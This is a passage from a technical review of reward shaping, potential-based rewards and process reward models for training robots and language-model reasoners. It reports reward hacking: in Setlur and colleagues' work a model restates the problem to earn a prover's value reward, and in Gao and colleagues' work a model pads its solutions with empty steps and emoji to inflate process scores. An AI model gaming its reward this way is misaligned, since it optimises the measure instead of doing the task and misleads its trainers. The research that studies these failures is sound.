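r + γV*(s′) − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

which is the action's advantage under optimal play. It is 0 for the best action and negative for every other, so an agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead.

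The true optimal values are 0.9 for the fork, 1 for the corridor and 0 for the dead end. Going left now earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and going right earns −0.9, so the robot learns about its mistake on the step where it makes it.

This differs from the progress signal of the first section, which used the value of the policy being trained and averaged to zero. With V*, the signal averages to zero only for an optimal policy and is negative on average for any other. Anyone who already had V* would have little need to train an agent, so Ng and colleagues gave methods for building rough substitutes from the distance to the goal or from a list of subgoals.

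*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) clarified how the potential affects a learner by comparing two Q-learning agents. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects one entry after each step. One agent receives shaping rewards. The other receives only the task reward, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s.

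If both agents have the same experience, their tables change by the same amounts. The correction is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the current estimate. The first agent receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as part of its reward. The second gets the same terms from its table, because its value for the next state includes Φ(s′) and its current estimate includes Φ(s). The two tables therefore always differ by exactly Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. An agent that chooses by comparing actions will make the same choices with either table, and Wiewiora notes that nearly all the usual selection rules work this way.

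Shaping is thus equivalent to a set of initial guesses. Good guesses start the agent close to the answer, and the agent can correct bad ones through experience because it still receives the task reward. When the agent stores its values in a table, Wiewiora recommends entering the guesses there directly and leaving the reward unchanged. He thought shaping might still be useful when the states are continuous, as they are for a robot with a camera.

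Shaping lowers a state's value and each of its action values by Φ(s), so the advantage Q − V doesn't change. A policy-gradient method with exact advantages would therefore make the same updates with or without shaping. In practice, the method estimates advantages from limited experience, often before its first success. Any speed-up must come from improving these estimates, which a good potential can help with.

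### From hand-made to learned potentials

In *Perceptual Values from Observation*, Edwards and Isbell (2019) learned the potential from recordings of experts. They assumed that each recording ends in success, gave the last state a value of 1 and multiplied by γ for each step back towards the start. As with elapsed-time labels, this method needs only what the expert saw, not the expert's actions or rewards.

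Edwards and Isbell tried two ways of using the result. The first trains the agent's action values directly on γV(s′), so the agent heads for whichever next state the network rates highest. They worried that this signal might be too strong if the network is wrong about some states, because the agent could get stuck in a state that the network overrates. So they also offered a second way, which uses the difference, γV(s′) − V(s), as a shaping reward.

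The fork example shows why the worry is reasonable. An agent trained directly on the bad estimates values the right path at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the left at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. These values stay the same however long the agent waits in the dead end, because they don't depend on its experience. An agent that adds the same estimates to the task reward as a potential eventually learns to go left.

However, Edwards and Isbell's printed formula sets the reward equal to the difference, without a separate task reward. Taken literally, the formula loses the guarantee, because the theorem preserves whatever is optimal under the task reward, and if that reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal.

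Their experiment doesn't settle which use is better. In CoinRun, a platform game with newly generated levels and a single coin to reach, both versions learned significantly faster than standard reinforcement learning. The averages cover only five runs, on easy levels. Edwards and Isbell suggest that the two uses may perform alike because training on the learned values in effect sets the starting action values. Wiewiora had shown that setting those values is equivalent to shaping.

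A more direct test came in June 2026, when researchers made the potential wrong on purpose. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, had a small vision-language model look at pairs of camera images and judge which was closer to the goal. They trained a network on these judgements and used its score as a potential, which they kept updating as the agent learned. (The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, though later work extends it to changing ones.)

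To control the error rate, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that knew the true distances, then flipped a chosen share of its labels. They trained a simulated robot arm to open a door, with 20 runs per setting. The agents learned the task even when every label was wrong. Runs with mostly wrong labels tended to learn more slowly at first than runs with only the task reward, but they did better over the whole of training. Müller and Kudenko tentatively attribute the overall gain to better exploration.

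They also compared shaping with adding the learned score itself, rather than its change, to the task reward. Adding the score directly helped about as much as shaping on two of five tasks, but interfered with learning a good policy on the other three. Shaping beat the task reward alone on all five. Each of these comparisons used five runs. On the button-pressing task, shaping even beat a reward designed by hand, although the vision-language model's judgements were right only 59% of the time.

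### Event2Reward: teaching the potential about setbacks

Even if a completely wrong potential is safe, a better one may be worth the effort, because safety doesn't guarantee faster learning. Potentials trained to predict what share of a demonstration has elapsed can slow learning because their training data shows only steady success. When a robot in training drops a cup, such a model may keep predicting rising progress and reward the drop.

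Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, address this by training on real setbacks. Their reward is

r_shaped = r_env + β[γp(t+1) − p(t)],

where r_env is the task reward, p is the model's estimate of progress between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the shaping, normally 1. Finished states get a potential of zero. This is the formula from 1999 with a vision-language model as Φ.

It is hard to say how much progress remains after a robot drops a cup, but the state is clearly worse than the one just before. Nie and colleagues therefore label the direction of the change and leave its size open. They collected about 100,000 recordings of real robots and kept some 73,000, of which nearly 47,000 were failures. Human annotators and a language model independently marked four kinds of event, each of which constrains the model's estimates:

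- During a stall, progress should stay close to its level at the start of the stall.
- During a setback from which the robot recovers, progress should be lower than both before the loss and after the recovery.
- If a failed attempt never gets past some point, later estimates shouldn't exceed the estimate at that point.
- After a loss that the robot never makes good, progress should stay below its earlier level.

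For illustration, suppose a cup slips and is then picked up again, and the model estimates 0.60 before the slip and 0.55 after the recovery. If the required margin is 0.10, any estimate above 0.45 for the cup on the table incurs a penalty equal to the square of the excess. An estimate of 0.50 incurs a penalty of 0.05² = 0.0025, and an estimate of 0.40 incurs none. Steady successful recordings still get elapsed-time labels, which fix the scale.

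Both elapsed-time labels and event labels were necessary. In a controlled comparison on four simulated tasks, the success rate averaged over training was 36.7% with both and 19.6% with elapsed time alone. It was 19.4% when judgements about which of two whole attempts was better replaced the event labels. A model trained further on event labels alone ordered the states best, but its estimates varied by only about 0.002 within an attempt, so the shaping reward was almost zero.

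On attempts with an unrecovered loss, even the combined model's estimates satisfied the labelled relations only 54% of the time, up from 42% with elapsed time alone. A model this unreliable would be risky to use as a reward on its own, which makes the guarantee more valuable.

The main test covered 40 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a robot manipulation benchmark. A pretrained robot policy stayed frozen while reinforcement learning trained a correction to it. The table shows success rates in per cent after a fixed training budget, averaged over five runs. Robo-Dopamine is the hop-based model of Tan and colleagues, and Robometer combines elapsed-time labels with comparisons between whole attempts.

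| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 36.8 | 47.4 | 66.4 | 26.8 | 44.4 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 31.7 | 47.5 |
| Robometer | 34.0 | 60.6 | 56.4 | 40.9 | 48.0 |
| Event2Reward | 46.9 | 72.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 | 62.5 |

Event2Reward and Robometer used the same 200 recordings to adapt to each group of tasks, while Robo-Dopamine used one demonstration per task. Comparing Event2Reward with Robometer is therefore fairer than comparing it with Robo-Dopamine.

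Nie and colleagues measured success rates on real robot arms after 30 minutes of training. On three precise insertion tasks, such as fitting a plug into a socket, Event2Reward reached 60.0%, compared with 37.8% for Robometer and 23.3% for the task reward alone. On three easier manipulation tasks, the rates were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%, respectively. In a separate test on the plug task, the robot first succeeded ten times in a row after 15 minutes with shaping and after about 45 minutes without it, but each condition was run only once.

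These results support the claim that a good progress signal speeds learning. They don't test whether the goal stays the same, since nobody trained the policies long enough to see what behavior they would converge to.

### When shaping slows learning

The main objection to this view is that a signal can leave the optimum unchanged and still make it harder to reach. There is a hint of this in the LIBERO results, where robots trained with Robometer scored 10 percentage points lower on the Goal tasks than robots trained with only the task reward.

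The fork shows how a potential can cause such a delay. Wiewiora's equivalence lets us treat the bad potential as a set of starting values. Suppose the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate and replaces an old estimate completely after each step. By luck it goes left on its first attempt, and it uses the corridor's old value to update its estimate for going left to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The corridor's value rises to 1 only afterwards, when the agent reaches the goal.

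The agent found the goal on its first attempt, but the bad potential makes it go right on the next, and its estimate for that path becomes 0.72. Each step of waiting then lowers the dead end's value by 10%. After 20 such steps, over one or more attempts, the agent's estimate for the right path falls below 0.09 and it tries the left again.

Wiewiora warned that in tasks where the agent must reach a goal, starting values that are too low can make the time to the first success grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Optimistic starting values keep the growth polynomial if the environment is deterministic, and a potential can have either effect.

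A case from October 2026 looks worse than a delay. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) built a system in which a backup policy takes over when the main policy proposes a dangerous action. A small state machine tracks how close the agent is to breaking a safety rule, and the backup policy learns from a penalty for breaking the rule. In one grid world, they shaped this penalty with two different potentials.

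The first potential rose as the state machine got closer to a violation. With it, learning became slightly unstable, and Goodall and Belardinelli write that "the algorithm converges suboptimally". The second potential counted the steps the state machine needed to return to its starting state. It made learning more stable, and the algorithm converged to the optimum.

The two potentials differed more with another method, which trains a single policy on the task reward minus a weighted safety penalty. With the first potential, the policy became as safe as possible but collected no reward. The second improved both safety and task performance.

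If potentials can't change the optimum, the two should have led to equally good policies. They didn't, partly because the experiment falls outside the theorem. The backup policy's cost is undiscounted until a violation occurs, while the shaping term is discounted throughout, so the terms don't cancel exactly. The theorem also requires a bounded potential, and the second one is infinite in the violating states. The result is therefore not a counterexample, and it comes from a single grid world.

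But those grounds aren't enough to dismiss the result, because the same thing could happen with every condition met. The theorem describes which policies are optimal, not the path a learner takes towards them. A flat training curve shows that the policy has stopped changing, perhaps because the agent no longer tries the actions that would correct its estimates. With the single-policy method, the safety penalty had a weight of 10, while reaching a goal cell earned a reward of only 1, so the shaping term may have outweighed the task reward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the result to the difficulty of balancing penalties against rewards.

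Designers can reduce this risk by limiting the size of the potential. Müller and Kudenko cap theirs at 0.9 when the reward for reaching the goal is 1. Since the potential of a finished state is 0, a step that ends the task at the goal receives a reward of at least 0.1 (1 − 0.9), however high the potential of the state before it. Without the cap, a potential of 1.5 just before the goal would give the successful last step a reward of −0.5. The full return would still favour finishing, but an agent early in training could easily learn to avoid the goal.

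The guarantee is most useful when training can continue for a long time, because the agent then has time to recover from a bad potential. With a bad direct reward, more training only makes the agent better at the wrong task. The guarantee is less useful when there are only 30 minutes to train on a real robot. In that case, the only way to find out whether a potential helps is to train a second policy on the task reward alone and compare the two.

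## The view that progress should be measured under a different policy

A shaping reward does not change the goal, and when the value estimates are exact, it does not change the policy-gradient updates either. In work released in October 2024 and presented at ICLR 2025, Setlur and colleagues sought a step reward that does change the updates. They kept the outcome reward and added the change in a second policy's chance of success. They call the second policy the prover and the policy in training the base policy. A step earns credit if the prover is more likely to reach the right answer after the step than before it.

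At the time, process reward models with automatic labels had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 to 2% in reinforcement learning. These models scored each step by the value of the resulting state under the policy being trained, which Setlur and colleagues thought was the wrong thing to measure.

### Why the reward should be a change and not a value

The earlier beam-search example shows how ranking by value goes wrong. The search keeps two partial solutions at a time. It currently holds A, with a 0.60 chance of success, and B, with a 0.30 chance, and samples three next steps from each.

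| Step | Value after | Change | Value plus half the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.525 |
| A2 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.450 |
| A3 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.750 |
| B1 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.600 |
| B2 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.375 |
| B3 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.225 |

Ranking by value keeps A3 and A1 and drops B altogether. Adding half the change to the value is enough to keep B1 instead of A1.

This argument is about exploration, and it has limits. B1 leads to a state worth 0.50 and A1 to one worth 0.55, so A1 would be the better choice if the base policy had to finish from here. Keeping B1 helps only if the search continues long enough to benefit from having two different approaches. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that the problem doesn't arise in every case and that it disappears if the search can keep everything.

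Using values as rewards did more damage in reinforcement learning. When Setlur and colleagues added the base policy's action value to the outcome reward at every step, the training reward kept rising while accuracy on test problems fell quickly.

They also tried using the action value of a strong prover as the reward. The model learned to begin every answer with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", and it did not recover. If the prover solves a problem 95% of the time, restating the question earns 0.95 under this reward but would earn 0 under a progress reward. One printed answer restates a request to evaluate x² + y² − z² + 2xy at x = −3, y = 5 and z = −4, includes the comment that one only has to plug in the numbers, and gives −2 instead of the correct answer, −12.

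The appendix to the 2024 version of Setlur and colleagues' paper makes clear that this run rewarded the prover's value, not its progress. The run is easy to mistake for a failure of progress rewards because the paper mentions it while warning against strong provers. In theory, rewarding value is equivalent to rewarding progress, because the two differ only by a number that is the same for every step the model could take from a given state. That number cancels if the update takes every possible step into account, but it doesn't cancel in real training, which uses only a few sampled steps.

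### Why the policy's own progress adds nothing

If the base policy serves as its own prover, the progress reward only lengthens the policy-gradient update, as a higher learning rate would. With only the outcome reward, the update already weights each step, in effect, by its advantage A, because the value of the starting state cancels out on average. For text, the policy's own progress is also A, so adding α times that progress changes the weight to (1 + α)A and leaves the direction of the update the same.

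That holds for exact values, but estimates of the advantage from a limited number of samples are noisy, and better estimates can still help. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2024) improves them by running fresh completions from intermediate steps during training. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that this avoids the errors of a trained value model, but expect a smaller gain from it than from a well-chosen prover.

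The base policy's own progress is also of little use when the base policy is poor. If the policy almost always fails, its chance of success is close to 0 before and after nearly every step, so the difference is also close to 0.

### Provers that are too weak or too strong

A very weak prover has the same problem as a poor base policy. A very strong one fails for the opposite reason, which Setlur and colleagues illustrate with the equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. One sampled step is to subtract the second equation from twice the first, which is sound and immediately gives x = 1. Another is to conclude, falsely, that the equations imply 10x + 9y = 25.

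A very capable prover solves the problem after either step, because it detects the false claim and starts again, so both steps score 0. A moderately capable prover solves the problem after the sound step, but after the false one it continues from the error and arrives at x = 3, y = −1, so its chances of success distinguish the two steps.

To get provers of adjustable strength, Setlur and colleagues use *best-of-K* policies. Such a policy makes K attempts with the base policy and submits the best one. If the check on the attempts is perfect, it fails only when all K attempts fail, so its chance of success is

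1 − (1 − Q)^K,

where Q is the base policy's chance. Take a step that lifts Q from 0.10 to 0.20. With K = 4, the prover's chance goes from 0.34 to 0.59, a gain of about 0.25. With K = 32, it goes from 0.97 to nearly 1, a gain of about 0.03. The best K for this step is 6, but that depends heavily on where the step starts.

| Change in the base policy's chance | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
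| 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A best-of-32 prover is by far the most sensitive on problems the base policy almost never solves, but it is useless on problems the base policy usually solves. As training raises the base policy's success rate on a problem, the ideal K for that problem falls.

For any K, the formula gives a higher chance of success when Q is higher, so with exact values, a best-of-K prover ranks the steps from a given state exactly as the base policy does. The prover changes only the size of the differences between steps, enlarging them on hard problems and shrinking them on easy ones, which changes where the training effort goes. Its values also take little computation, since they require only a model that predicts Q for the base policy.

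### The effective reward and its two conditions

Setlur and colleagues weight each step in the policy gradient by

Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a),

where π is the base policy and μ the prover. They call this the *effective reward*. During training, the outcome of the attempt stands in for Q^π, and during search a trained model predicts it. Each step gets credit for its own change and not for later ones, which is why this bonus alters learning where a shaping reward would not. If the bonus were the only reward, the base policy would learn to imitate the prover or to do slightly better, and Setlur and colleagues want it to go well beyond that.

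Their theorem gives a lower bound on how much one small update improves the base policy. The bound is proportional to the average over states of

Var(A^μ) + E[A^μA^π],

with steps drawn from the base policy and α = 1. The variance is large if the prover separates the steps that the base policy tends to take. The other term is positive if the prover and the base policy broadly agree on which steps are good, and negative if they disagree. Setlur and colleagues conclude that a prover should separate the base policy's steps and should not rank them too differently from the base policy. They call such provers complementary. Nothing in either condition requires the prover to be the better mathematician, so a weak prover may be able to improve a strong policy.

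The earlier choice between two lines illustrates both conditions. The sound line has probability 0.75 and leads to success 70% of the time, while the faulty line has probability 0.25 and leads to success 30% of the time. The table compares several provers by their own chances of success after each line.

| Prover | After the sound line | After the faulty line | Sum in the theorem | Gain from a small update |
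|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (outcome reward only) | | | | 0.030 |
| The base policy itself | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| A complementary prover | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.180 | 0.090 |
| A very strong prover | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.033 |
| A prover that ranks the lines the wrong way round | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.060 | −0.030 |

The last column shows the gain at this one choice, per unit of learning rate. Applying the theorem's update rule directly gives this gain as Var(A^π) + E[A^μA^π], where the variance is the base policy's, not the prover's.

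In the bottom row, the published sum is positive, which should indicate an improvement, but the update makes the faulty line more likely. The effective reward now favours that line because the prover prefers it by 0.80, while the base policy prefers the sound line by only 0.40. The conflict appears to come from a reversed sign in the 2024 proof. The derivation leads to the prover's average advantage under the old policy minus its average under the new one, but the next line of the proof reverses the two terms.

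Most of the practical advice still holds after the correction. A prover still helps more if it separates the steps widely, provided that it agrees with the base policy about them. But wide separation does not make up for disagreement, so the condition "not too different" is too lenient. The corrected expression also implies that a base policy that almost never succeeds gains very little from any single update, however good the prover. The benefit has to build up over many updates, as rewards from the prover train the base policy to take steps that become useful later.

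When there are only two lines to choose from, every prover that agrees with the base policy acts like a higher learning rate. The complementary prover effectively triples the learning rate for this choice. Such provers differ from a uniform increase because they raise the rate more for some choices than for others.

### A test with a planted sequence

Setlur and colleagues first tried the idea on an artificial task where they could compute the values almost exactly. A small network generates ten tokens from a vocabulary of fifteen. It gets a reward of 1 if a hidden sequence of five tokens, such as 3 6 0 3 5, appears anywhere in its output, and 0 otherwise. The prover is a simple program that favours the correct next token whenever the most recent tokens match the beginning of the hidden sequence. An adjustable setting controls how strongly it favours that token.

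The base policy started out imitating a prover of strength 5. It learned the task perfectly in under 1,000 training iterations with a prover of strength 10, but still hadn't after 10,000 with the outcome reward alone. Provers helped only if their strength was between about 8 and 15. Outside that range, their progress was close to 0 in most states.

Training with the prover also led the base policy to produce parts of the hidden sequence within 100 iterations, so its chance of producing the whole sequence at least once rose about five times faster with the number of attempts.

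However, this prover has access to the hidden sequence, and the only thing left to choose is how reliably it continues that sequence. The experiment shows that a good prover can greatly speed up learning, but not whether anyone can find one for a real task.

### Searching for solutions to mathematics problems

The real task was MATH, a set of competition-style problems. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B) on worked solutions, then used them as the base policies. These models date from 2024 and are weak by current standards.

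The scoring model was trained on over 300,000 partial solutions for each base policy, with the value of each one estimated from 20 completions. Starting from many different solutions worked better when the budget for such data was small, while a large budget was better spent on running more completions from each partial solution to reduce the noise. Concentrating on the point where a promising attempt first goes wrong also worked better than sampling at random.

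The first experiments left the base policy unchanged and used the effective reward to guide a beam search. The baseline used an outcome reward model to pick the solution most likely to be right from N complete solutions. With a best-of-4 prover, the guided search was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate. It matched the baseline's accuracy at N = 128 with 5 times less computation for the 2B model, 2 times less for the 9B and 1.5 times less for the 27B, though one passage of the paper reports larger savings of 10, 10 and 5 times. On the 9B model, it was also about 8 times more efficient than a beam search guided by Q^π alone.

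For the 2B model, best-of-4 was the best prover at every beam size, ahead of best-of-2 and best-of-32. Setlur and colleagues also used the models as provers for one another. The 2B model did best with the 9B as its prover, and the 9B did best with the 27B. The 27B model did better with the weaker 9B as its prover than with itself.

Some of the gain may come from averaging out errors in the value estimates rather than from exploration. In a test where the prover was best-of-4 of the same model, the effective reward predicted the final outcome more accurately than the learned Q^π did at every step of a solution. This would be impossible if the learned Q^π were exact, because it would then equal the chance of success given the text so far, and no other function of that text can classify outcomes better.

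### Training with a prover

Setlur and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the 2B and 9B models with the effective reward and compared them with models trained on outcomes alone. Accuracy was higher by about 7 percentage points for the 2B model and 6 for the 9B. The runs with a prover reached the final accuracy of the outcome-only runs in a sixth of the training iterations for the 2B model and a fifth for the 9B. Across three random seeds, results ranged only from 25.7% to 25.9% for the 2B model and from 55.6% to 55.9% for the 9B.

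The trained models also produced more varied solutions. When the 2B model could make up to 128 attempts at each problem, the version trained with a prover solved over 7 percentage points more of the problems at least once. With 64 or more attempts, the version trained on outcomes alone did worse than the model before any reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues' explanation is that an outcome reward lowers the probability of every step in a failed solution, while the effective reward can still raise the probability of a good step in it.

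The fine-tuned 2B model was a better prover than the fine-tuned 9B model for both base policies. The base policies outperformed both provers within a few updates, but a scoring model trained once, on a fixed prover, kept helping.

This is the strongest evidence that a weaker policy can be a useful judge. It also suggests that the "different policy" can be closely related to the one being trained. The 2B base policy started as a slightly improved version of its prover, so the prover was essentially an earlier copy of the policy. The argument that a policy's own progress adds nothing assumes that the values are updated as the policy changes. Here the values were frozen, which was apparently enough to make progress a useful signal.

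The 9B model was the best prover for the 2B model during search, but the 2B model was the best prover for training it. Setlur and colleagues say they have no method for designing a good prover for a policy that keeps changing. They suggest training the prover and the policy together, as players in a game, but leave this to future work.

Setlur and colleagues tried to make the strong prover useful. The 9B model can solve many problems from almost any partial solution, so they discounted its success by the number of steps it still needed, hoping that a good step would at least reduce that number. The discounted 9B prover still did worse than the 2B prover without the discount. In their account, a strong prover tends to ignore the partial solution and write its own, which takes about the same number of steps whatever came before.

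The comparison by training iterations also leaves out the computation needed to train the scoring model. Its labels required about 6 million completions (300,000 partial solutions with 20 completions each). The 2B model's whole training run used about 320,000 solutions (10,000 batches of 32). The completions were shorter than full solutions, and one set of labels can serve several runs, but a single run still saves far fewer samples than the labels required.

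### Rewarding episodes of thought

The Gemma models wrote solutions of at most 512 tokens. Reasoning models write thousands, in which they try one approach, express doubt about it and try another. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of a prover to these longer texts. Setlur is a co-author, so the work is an extension by some of the same people, not an independent check.

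One method divides a model's reasoning into episodes, each ending where the model breaks off with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". The prover is the same model, interrupted by a message that time is up and it must give its best answer from the reasoning so far. An episode's progress is the increase in the chance that this immediate answer is correct.

For example, suppose the interrupted model would be right 20% of the time after its first episode, 20% after its second, 50% after its third and 45% after its fourth. The second episode gets a reward of 0, the third +0.30 and the fourth −0.05. The prover and the policy share one network, but they behave differently because the prover must answer immediately and the policy can keep thinking. The reward is therefore not redundant, as it would be if the policy measured its own progress.

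With this choice, an episode that rules out a tempting approach earns no reward unless it also improves the immediate guess, even though it may help a model that continues. Qu and colleagues leave open whether another prover would be better.

They wanted such a reward partly because a reward for the final answer alone doesn't discourage extra thinking that fails to improve accuracy. When they interrupted DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from early 2025, at different points on hard problems, they found that more thinking did not reliably help. On problems where the model used 41 to 45 episodes, its accuracy often stayed level from one episode to the next and sometimes fell. Stopping it earlier and taking a majority vote over several immediate answers worked better.

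In the reinforcement learning version of their method, Qu and colleagues stop an attempt after a random number of episodes. From that point, half of the new samples continue reasoning and half answer immediately. They calculate the progress bonus by comparing the two halves. They compared this method with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over five sets of mathematics problems for two 1.5-billion-parameter models.

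| Training | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 44.9 |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 55.0 | 46.0 |
| Outcome reward with a length penalty | 50.8 | not tested |
| Outcome reward with the progress bonus | 55.9 | 47.1 |

Qu and colleagues correctly describe this as two to three times the gain from outcome rewards, but the difference is only about one percentage point. The largest advantage over GRPO for the first model was 2.7 points on AIME 2024, or less than one problem in a competition set of 30. Both models had already learned from earlier reinforcement learning or from a stronger model, so they had less room to improve.

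The reductions in length are more convincing. On the second model, the bonus reached the same accuracy as outcome training with 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer tokens. The length penalty also shortened the answers, but it clearly reduced accuracy. The progress bonus does not reward a model for stopping an episode that is helping, which may explain why it avoided that loss.

### Later tests

Independent tests of the prover idea are harder to find than citations of it. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses the effective reward as a baseline for a new way of labelling steps. It estimates the value part of that reward by sampling completions from the current policy, and the progress part by sampling them from a reference policy.

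*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) replaces the prover with a language model that judges the steps directly, and uses its scores to supplement the outcome reward. With these scores, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, needed fewer training steps to reach a given success rate on MATH, as did a robot policy on a simulated task. This supports step rewards in general, but it also suggests that some of their benefit does not require a second policy to finish the work. Like the Gemma comparison, this one counts training steps, so it leaves out the compute needed to run the judge.

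*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) addresses that omission. It names a prover's progress as one source of step rewards and compares four ways of training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH, each with a budget of 12.25 million generated tokens. Under that budget, training on outcomes alone can run three times as long. Qu and colleagues expect their method to keep its lead when total computation is equal, but they did not run that comparison.

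The design also includes an outcome-only baseline with a retuned learning rate. This control is essential for provers, because a prover that merely agrees with the base policy can look helpful just by making the updates larger.

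## The view that learned step rewards must be bounded or give way to outcomes

Shaping rewards and provers both add a learned signal to the outcome reward. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added ordinary process scores to the outcome reward, and their model became worse at mathematics than before training. Failures like this have led some researchers to limit how much reward a learned score can contribute. Others have stopped using learned scores to train reasoning.

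### A reward for every step, useful or not

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. The model received a success reward for a correct final answer and a score from a process reward model for every step. Each score was an estimate of whether the solution so far was correct, not the change in that estimate from the previous step.

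Before training, the model solved 24.90% of the MATH test problems with greedy decoding. Training on the success reward alone raised this to 30.58%. With the process scores added, accuracy was 11.16% after one pass through the training problems, and later passes lowered it further.

The model had learned to write empty steps. When asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it wrote "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. Much later, its steps were just one word or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but each one still increased the total reward. The rewards for the attempt totaled 146.42, while a correct answer was worth only 5.

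The training labels help explain the high scores. Gao and colleagues used the cruder label from *Math-Shepherd*, which counts a step as correct if any of 8 completions by a larger model succeeds, so an empty step gets the same label as a useful one. A label based on the change in the chance of success would have been close to 0 for most empty steps.

To test this explanation, Gao and colleagues padded a correct solution by adding nonsense steps such as "Step done" to the end, repeating a step from the middle, or repeating the last sentence. The first two kinds of padding raised the summed process scores far above those of the original solution.

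Two common remedies didn't work either. Even with a penalty for each step, all three kinds of padding could still beat the original solution. Dividing the total score by the number of steps still favoured a solution that repeated its last sentence enough times, because extra copies of a high-scoring step can raise the average. If three steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, their average is 0.80, and ten more copies of the last step raise it to 0.88.

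### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies that limit the total. The first, Clip, replaces each process score with

min(score − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. If η is 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.20 earns −0.70. No step can earn a positive process reward, so padding is worthless at best, and it costs more the longer it goes on if the padded steps score below the threshold.

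The second, Delta, rewards each step with the difference between its score and that of a neighbouring step, so most of the scores cancel when summed. The two can also be combined, with Clip applied first. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH when the model always chooses its most probable token and when it samples its answers at random.

| Training reward | Most probable tokens | Sampled answers |
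|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Success reward only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Success and raw process scores (first pass) | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Success and Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Success and Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Success, Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Both remedies prevented the collapse, but they added little to the success reward. On the 5,000 test problems, the best combination solved 43 more than the success reward alone, Delta solved 5 more, and Clip solved 14 fewer. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.65 percentage points from the choice of problems alone, so even the largest of these differences could be due to chance. The best combination gained 6.54 points over the untrained model, and the success reward alone gained 5.68.

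The gains were slightly clearer for sampled answers. Gao and colleagues trained six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When answers were sampled, the combination beat the success reward on MATH for all six, by an average of 1.2 points. When the models always chose the most probable token, the average gain was 0.4 points, and one model did worse with the combination.

Gao and colleagues also tried adding a learned outcome reward model, which predicts whether the final answer is right. Accuracy was 30.57%, almost the same as without it. They suggest that such a prediction adds no new information when the training program can check the answer itself.

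### Why Delta subtracts in the opposite order

Delta subtracts the next score from the current one, the reverse of the progress convention. If r_k is the process score after step k of a K-step solution, most steps earn r_k − r_(k+1). Step K − 1 earns its full score, r_(K−1), and step K earns only the success reward. A step therefore gets a positive reward when the score falls afterwards, which looks like the sign error that would teach an agent to move away from its goal.

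Delta avoids this because PPO judges a step by its return and not by its immediate reward. Without discounting, the later scores cancel:

(r_k − r_(k+1)) + (r_(k+1) − r_(k+2)) + … + r_(K−1) = r_k.

Gao and colleagues state the result as a theorem. For every step except the last,

return = α × r_k + success reward,

where α is the weight on the process scores. For the last step, the return is the success reward alone.

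The counting problem from the first section shows the effect. The table treats the values after each line as process scores, with α = 1 and a success reward of 1. In the last column, progress has the usual order and the finished solution has a potential of 0.

| Line | Score before | Score after | Delta's process reward | Return with Delta | Return with usual progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct counts) | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.30 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
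| 2 (false total) | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 1.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 (correction) | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.70 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 (final answer) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Once the other scores cancel, Delta leaves the score after the step, whereas usual progress leaves the score before the step, with a minus sign. Under usual progress, line 2 has a return of 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, and any other line that led to a correct answer from the same point would have the same return. As with any shaping reward, the score left over under usual progress therefore can't give one possible next line an advantage over another.

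Delta favours some lines over others, even when both solutions end correctly. If the model had written a sound second line with a score of 0.75, its return would have been 1.75 instead of 1.30. This is close to the one-step credit that Setlur and colleagues give to a prover's progress.

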